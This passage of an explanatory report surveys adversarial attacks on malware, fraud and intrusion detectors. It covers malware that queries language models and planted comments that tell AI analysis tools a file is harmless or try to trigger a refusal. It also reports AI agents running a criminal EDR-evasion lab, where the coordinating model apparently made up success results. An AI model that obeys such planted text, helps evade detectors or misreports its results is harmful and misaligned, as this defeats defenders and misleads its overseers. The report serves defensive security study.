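The reported tests do not settle this. The 92.1% result came from a generator trained independently of the detector, so it measured whether attacks transfer from one model to another. Abdulazeez acknowledges that attacks designed to defeat adversarial training could succeed more often. Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues ran no test of this kind on their class-specific GANs. Their stress tests changed the mix of traffic but did not optimise individual records.

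### Retraining the detector

All of these detectors still stay fixed after training. A defender could retrain them regularly, but the benefit depends on how quickly the attacker adapts. Suppose a new detector catches every attack until the attacker adapts, which takes one day. A defender who retrains every 30 days is then protected for one day in 30. To be protected half the time, the defender would have to retrain every two days.

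Training models of this size takes little computing. Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues estimate that updating an existing generator for one type of attack would take 10 to 15 minutes and training a new one 45 to 60 minutes, without changing the generators for other types. Abdulazeez's complete training took about eight hours on a single graphics card. These times exclude noticing, recording and labelling a new attack, which is likely to take longer than the training.

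Generated examples reduce the labelling work, because altered malware that still works keeps its label without anyone having to examine it. This applies only to attacks that the defender's own generator can produce. Analysts still have to identify new kinds of attack from real incidents.

The most direct evidence comes from Hu and Tan's experiment with MalGAN, in which retraining gave no lasting protection against an attacker with unlimited access to each new detector. Retraining is more useful against attackers who reuse old tools, and against ordinary changes in traffic that would reduce any detector's accuracy over time. Keeping examples from earlier rounds in the training data would at least prevent old attacks from working again, but the training set would grow with every round.

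### Randomising the choice of detector

A defender can also train several detectors and pick one at random for each input. This needs no extra labels, because the detectors can all learn from the same data. If each detector is equally likely to be picked, the expected accuracy on ordinary inputs is the average of their accuracies. Two detectors with accuracies of 95% and 91% would average 93%, which is two percentage points lower than always using the better one.

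Mixing networks has brought image classifiers only small measured benefits relative to the computing required, as in Meunier and colleagues' experiments. Mixing detectors that share weaknesses would achieve even less, and detectors may share weaknesses if they all learn from the output of one generator.

Unlike retraining, randomisation can keep working after the attacker has studied it, as long as the defender keeps the random choices unpredictable and limits how many times the attacker can try.

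### Changing the features

Retraining and randomisation usually leave the detector's features unchanged. Changing the features would force an attacker who uses a method like MalGAN to redesign the generator. The defender can reuse old labels if the original programs or packets are still on file, because the labels apply to the programs or packets themselves. A defender who stored only the feature values would have to collect and label new data.

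NAttack gives some idea of how much the choice of features matters. Piplai and colleagues repeated their attack without altering the features that most influenced the detector's output.

| Features left unaltered | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| The most influential one | 72% |
| The two most influential | 60% |
| The three most influential | 41% |

Protecting three of the 26 features more than halved the success rate, but the attacker still succeeded two times in five by altering the rest. The detector still used all 26 features in this test, so the table shows what happens when an attacker cannot alter the important ones. A defender who removed those features from the detector would also lose the information in them, and Piplai and colleagues did not measure how much that would reduce its accuracy.

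Changing the features has a lasting benefit only if it limits what the attacker can do. If the new features are merely unfamiliar, the attacker can learn what they are and train a new generator. A feature that the attacker cannot control remains useful even after the attacker learns its role. For example, a fraudster cannot lower the postcode rate used by the fraud detector by lying on a form. The fraudster could still choose a postcode with a lower rate, so the defender also has to consider which substitutes are available.

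## Reports from deployed systems and from practitioners

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the detector, the data and the limits on the attacker. The documented uses of generative models by criminals and state-backed hackers are quite different, and most involve language models that write code or image generators that produce false identities. There appears to be no documented case of a criminal training a GAN or CTGAN to evade a detector.

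*AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (Erukude, Marella and Veluru, 2026) reviews more than 70 publications from 2017 to 2025. Its table of threats lists GANs only as a tool for making deepfakes. Under attacks on machine-learning models, the table lists methods such as FGSM and PGD, and its real-world examples are misclassified images and the evasion of models in self-driving vehicles. None of these examples is a crime against a fraud, malware or intrusion detector. However, the survey could easily have missed a rare case, and its categories are loose. Its examples of automated malware generation include WannaCry, a 2017 ransomware worm that spread by itself but was not written by AI.

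A GAN attack could also go unrecognised. A bank that discovers a fraudulent application sees the values in it, but not how they were chosen. But malware that calls a language model contains the request it sends, and code written by a language model often has telltale comments. Language models therefore probably account for a larger share of known attacks than of all attacks.

### AI-related malware on monitored computers

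The most direct count comes from *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) by Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples from its own analysis service, VirusTotal and published research. It included any sample in which AI played a part in the malware's function, delivery or branding, even cryptocurrency miners whose only link to AI was "ChatGPT" in the file name.

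Unit 42 then searched for each sample's hash, a fingerprint of the file's exact contents, in records from customers' computers running its security software. It found 12 of the 405, or 3%, and the software had raised an alert for all 12. Unit 42 concludes that AI changed how people wrote the malware but did not help it evade detection.

Most of the other samples were demonstrations, files companies had used to test their own security, or ordinary malware with AI branding. Some of the demonstration ransomware asked for payment to a Bitcoin address whose funds nobody can recover.

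The 12 samples are a poor test of whether AI helps malware evade detection, because several had little to do with AI. One was a file that attackers had delivered alongside AI-themed lures. The clearest case of AI-written code is FunkSec, ransomware that several research teams believe a language model helped to write. Unit 42 counts seven FunkSec variants in its text but lists hashes for eight, the number needed to reach 12. It reports that the attackers built the seven variants within six days and takes this as a sign of AI assistance, although a programmer could do that without AI. FunkSec also tries to switch off Windows Defender, which is more direct than deceiving it.

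The most widespread of the 12 posed as a recipe application and reached more than 50 organisations. It got past one layer of defence without using AI, because its valid digital signature at first kept the software's static check from flagging it. The software then detected that the signer was rare among the organisation's files and that the contents looked compressed or encrypted. The software blocked the file after a test run on Palo Alto Networks' servers confirmed that it was malicious.

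### What a security firm can count

A firm's statement that it blocked every attack covers only the attacks it knows about. Suppose 1,000 malicious files reach a firm's customers and its software recognises 900. If nobody discovers the other 100, the firm can truthfully report that it blocked every attack it saw.

Searching old records for hashes partly solves this problem, because it can reveal a file that the software missed at the time if someone has identified that file since. But changing a single byte gives a file a new hash, so an attacker who generated a new variant for each victim could escape the search. Variants of the 97% of samples that Unit 42 did not find may therefore have been on customers' computers.

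The records from customers' computers also cover only December 2024 to June 2025, so they contain no malware created between then and the report's publication in August 2026. They exclude computers protected by other firms' products or by none, where an attack might have succeeded more easily.

Security firms also sell defences, so they have reasons to stress the danger and to praise their products. Two days after Unit 42's reassuring malware count, Kapko (2026) reported in *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power from defenders to attackers* that the same team had warned that organisations were unprepared for attacks by AI agents. In November 2026, on the day Google's threat researchers published their latest findings on such attacks, the company's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) promoted a Google product that defends against them.

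Unit 42's malware count and its warning can both be true, because the count covers files from a period that ended in mid-2025, while the warning concerned agents that carry out intrusions. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), also from Unit 42, describes attackers who automated intrusions on several platforms with autonomous agents that used standard tools. An attacker whose agent can break in with such tools has less need to generate a file that deceives a malware classifier.

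Another firm's figures show how much a count depends on what analysts include. Sophos reviewed 86 cases from July 2025 to June 2026 that its monitoring service had tagged as involving AI, and confirmed that an attacker had used AI in only 34 of them. Its analysts then added four cases from other investigations. One of the four involved an attempt to evade detection.

### A criminal laboratory for evasion

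Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes a malware laboratory that is the closest known counterpart to the adaptive attacks in the research literature. The laboratory's owner repeatedly tested malicious programs against endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which monitor what programs do on a computer and can stop them. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* reported the discovery in June 2026. Sophos linked the laboratory to a ransomware group that was still active at the time.

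The attacker set up several virtual machines. One ran Sophos's product, another ran its competitor CrowdStrike's, and a third had no EDR product and served as a control. The attacker also tested programs against Microsoft's Defender. With the control, the attacker could tell whether a defence had stopped a program or the program did not work, a check missing from many of the academic experiments on malware.

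An attacker used a Python program to wrap malicious code in layers of encryption and other disguises, and built nearly 80 modules with it to test more than 70 evasion techniques. AI agents extracted techniques from security firms' research blogs, prepared the test machines, ran the experiments and reported the results. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, coordinated the work and set rules for the others. A person reviewed the results and decided what to try next.

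This was an adaptive attack, since the attacker kept revising the programs against particular products. It used no GAN, gradient or substitute model. The attacker had access to the products themselves, which is better than having a substitute and is what Hu and Tan assumed in their MalGAN experiment.

Testing on a real product can also expose the attacker, a risk that their experiment left out. Sophos found the laboratory because a machine that had appeared in a customer's account sent alerts about malicious files in a folder named "test". An attacker could prevent such alerts by disconnecting the machine from the internet, but the test might then leave out checks that run on the firm's servers.

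It is unclear how well the programs worked. The agents reported that most modules failed at first and that nearly all succeeded after several rounds of revision, but the test output that Sophos recovered did not support this. Help Net Security quotes Rafe Pilling, Sophos's director of threat intelligence, as saying that the language model had probably made up some of its results. Sophos had a commercial interest in finding that its product had held up, but the laboratory's own records would have been unreliable evidence even without that interest.

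### Malware that calls a language model

Since 2025, some malware has queried a language model while running on a victim's computer. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), from Google's threat-intelligence group, lists four families that do this.

| Malware | What the language model does | Google's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the malware's code to evade antivirus software | Experimental |
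| PROMPTLOCK | Writes scripts that search, steal and encrypt files | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writes commands that collect documents and system information | Used in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Searches the infected computer for passwords and other secrets | Used in operations |

The one malware family that used a model to evade detection was experimental, and the two deployed in real operations used models for other tasks. PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine, was the first malware Google had seen querying a language model in a live operation.

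Of the reported malware, PROMPTFLUX comes closest to the laboratory work on rewriting malicious code. One version asked Google's Gemini model to rewrite the whole program every hour, so that scanners that look for known code would miss it. However, the author had disabled the function that installed the new code, and Google judged that the malware could not yet compromise a computer. Google describes no step that sends the model the detection result for the last version. Without such feedback, the model would keep rewriting the program but could not build on the changes that had helped it avoid detection.

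A company can interfere with a program that depends on its model. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTFLUX and trained Gemini to refuse requests like the ones it sent. An attacker could avoid this by using an openly available model, but running one on the victim's computer would require a large download and might noticeably slow the machine.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* describes a later example, HONESTCUE, which Google identified in September 2025. It requests code from Gemini and runs it directly in memory. A scanner that reads only files on disk would not detect that code.

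The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) adds PROMPTSPY, a program that gives attackers control of an Android phone. It sends Gemini a description of the screen, and Gemini replies with the places to tap or swipe. PROMPTSPY uses these replies to keep itself in the phone's list of recent apps. Its operators can replace its Gemini access keys remotely, so blocking one key would not stop it for long.

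The same edition describes two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that hackers linked to Russia used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain harmless code that a language model wrote as camouflage. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks 32 times whether the computer is set to daylight saving time. As in MalGAN, the attacker only adds features. But Google does not report that anyone chose the additions by testing them on a detector, or that the additions lowered the detection rate. In CANFAIL, the model also left comments explaining that some blocks of code were unused, which helped analysts recognise the camouflage.

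By May 2026, attackers were using CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM against real targets, though Google described these uses of AI for evasion as "often experimental". The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says that attackers are increasingly moving from simple prompts to systems of several autonomous agents. Such systems could supply the feedback that PROMPTFLUX lacked and that the criminal laboratory tried to provide.

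### Text aimed at AI analysis tools

Defenders now use language models to analyse suspicious files, which gives attackers a new target. An analysis tool extracts the readable text from a file and passes it to the model with a question, such as whether the file is malicious. If the text contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it, which security researchers call prompt injection.

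Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, examined 84 malware samples that contained text aimed at AI tools. Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the network company Cisco, where Fetterman works, collected the samples between January 2025 and July 2026. They belong to four families. The earliest, FRUITSHELL, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It begins with a comment to AI tools that falsely describes the script as harmless and as serving an innocent purpose.

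The planted text is meant to make the file an adversarial example. It also avoids the main difficulty that Pierazzi and colleagues identified for attacks on real programs, because a computer ignores comments when it runs a script, so adding one cannot break the malware. The attacker needs no gradient, no training data and hardly any skill.

In Talos's tests, the best techniques swayed the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. That is far below MalGAN's near-total success against its laboratory detectors, but the attack requires almost no resources. Repeating the analysis could reduce the attack's effect. If the runs were independent, a defender who analysed each file three times and acted on any single warning would miss 0.35³, or about 4%, of the files. But the same text is likely to mislead the same model repeatedly, so using three different models would probably help more.

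The 35% is also not the share of malware that gets past a complete defence, because other detectors usually examine the file too. Fetterman argues that the technique is always detectable, since the text has to be readable to influence the model. A filter for known phrases would still miss a reworded version. More generally, Fetterman recommends building analysis tools that treat any text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction.

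So far, many attackers have not reworded the text. Talos found FRUITSHELL's comment copied word for word in nine other scripts by at least four authors. Attacks often spread this way, with one person inventing a trick and others copying it.

FRUITSHELL itself may not have begun as a criminal tool. Google lists it as used in operations, while Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes it as a script for penetration testers, whom companies hire to test their security. Both could be right, because the script is publicly available.

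Some attackers try to make the model refuse to answer instead of persuading it that the file is safe. In September 2026, *GuardBreaker*, published on the security firm ESET's news site WeLiveSecurity, described a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script asked for help building a weapon. The group apparently hoped the model's safety rules would make it stop reading before it reached the malicious part, which downloaded more malware.

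The comment is good evidence of intent, but ESET does not document a case in which it worked. The trick succeeds if the scanner passes every file that the model declines to analyse, but if the scanner sends such files to a person, the comment draws attention to the malware.

WeLiveSecurity also describes attacks through public collections of software packages. One package repeated the same short phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code, apparently to reach the limit on how much text the model can read at once. Other packages contained false instructions telling the model to report them as clean.

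Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an earlier, less threatening sample. The program looked like an unfinished prototype, and the paper showed that the instructions planted in it failed against some language models. Just over a year later, a state-aligned group used the technique against a real target, although whether the attack worked is unproven.

### Generated faces and documents in identity checks

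Banks and other companies often ask new customers to submit an identity document and a photograph or video of their face. Google found advertisements on English- and Russian-language criminal forums for deepfake tools that could be used to pass these "know your customer" checks. The advertisements show that sellers expect demand, but not that the tools work.

In November 2024 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the part of the US Treasury that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, issued an alert about deepfakes. It had received more reports of suspected deepfakes since 2023. Criminals had altered or generated images for driving licences and passports, and some had opened accounts with identities that the banks suspected were AI-generated. They then used the accounts to receive and launder money from other frauds.

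The alert does not show how often a machine-learning model made the wrong decision, because people also carry out identity checks. MITRE, a US research organisation, describes a clearer case in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Two people in China bought photographs of faces and used software to turn them into videos in which the faces moved and blinked. They used a modified phone to feed the videos to a tax authority's face-recognition system in place of the camera's picture. According to ATLAS, the scheme began in 2018 and brought in about $77 million.

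This is a documented criminal use of synthetic media against a machine-learning model, but it differs from the attacks in the GAN literature. There is no evidence that the criminals trained a generator on the system's outputs. The video passed because it resembled the right person, so an ordinary realistic generator was enough. With the modified phone, the criminals also did not have to turn a generated image into something a camera would record.

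Identity checks are unusually vulnerable to generative models because a face-recognition system is supposed to accept a perfect imitation of a customer's face. Imitating past fraud perfectly, by comparison, gives an attacker no advantage against a fraud detector. The defender of an identity check needs other evidence that the person is present, such as proof that the picture came directly from a camera.

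Figures for the growth of this kind of fraud are hard to interpret. Erukude and colleagues repeat an estimate that deepfake incidents rose by 1,740% in North America in a year, and that identity fraud accounted for almost three-quarters of cases. They do not give the number of incidents, and a rise from 5 cases to 92 would give the same percentage as a rise from 5,000 to 92,000.

Their survey also lists a 2024 fraud in Hong Kong, in which criminals used deepfakes of a chief financial officer and other colleagues in a video meeting to steal $25 million. That attack deceived a person, so it doesn't show how well detectors resist generated inputs.

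### Surveys and interviews of practitioners

Surveys of practitioners can reach companies that never publish their incidents. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations about how they secured their machine-learning systems. Twenty-five said they lacked the right tools. The interviewees worried more about poisoning of training data than about evasion.

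Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), asking which attacks respondents had encountered and which ones concerned them. Some reported attacks on deployed systems. Organisations that had faced threats, or expected to become targets, had put more defences in place. Respondents who already knew about machine-learning security judged the threats differently from those who did not.

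That last result makes such surveys harder to use as a measure of danger, because respondents' answers reflect what they have learned as well as what has happened to their companies. Respondents also cannot report attacks that nobody noticed. A fraud team that finds a missed fraud months later may be unable to tell whether the fraudster studied the detector or was lucky.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a 2022 paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and industry, argued that researchers had misjudged how attackers work. It combined three case studies from practice with a review of recent papers on adversarial machine learning at leading security conferences. In one case study, phishing pages had caused trouble for a commercial detector through simple visual changes, such as altered logos. The paper concluded that attackers mostly rely on simple, low-effort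 tactics, and that security teams have therefore given little priority to defences against the more elaborate attacks in the literature.

The later incidents largely fit this description. Planting a comment in a script is simpler than anything in the GAN literature, and the criminal laboratory of 2026 used trial and error. But the argument depends on how much effort an attack takes, and AI agents like those in the laboratory have reduced that effort since 2022. Criminals may therefore start to compute gradients without needing to understand them.

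How useful a gradient would be to attackers depends on their access to the target. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse and colleagues, 2023) compared the assumptions behind the six most studied kinds of attack with the way 271 practitioners used AI at work. Every kind of attack was possible in at least some real settings, but researchers often assumed attackers had access they would rarely have in practice, such as to the model or its training data.
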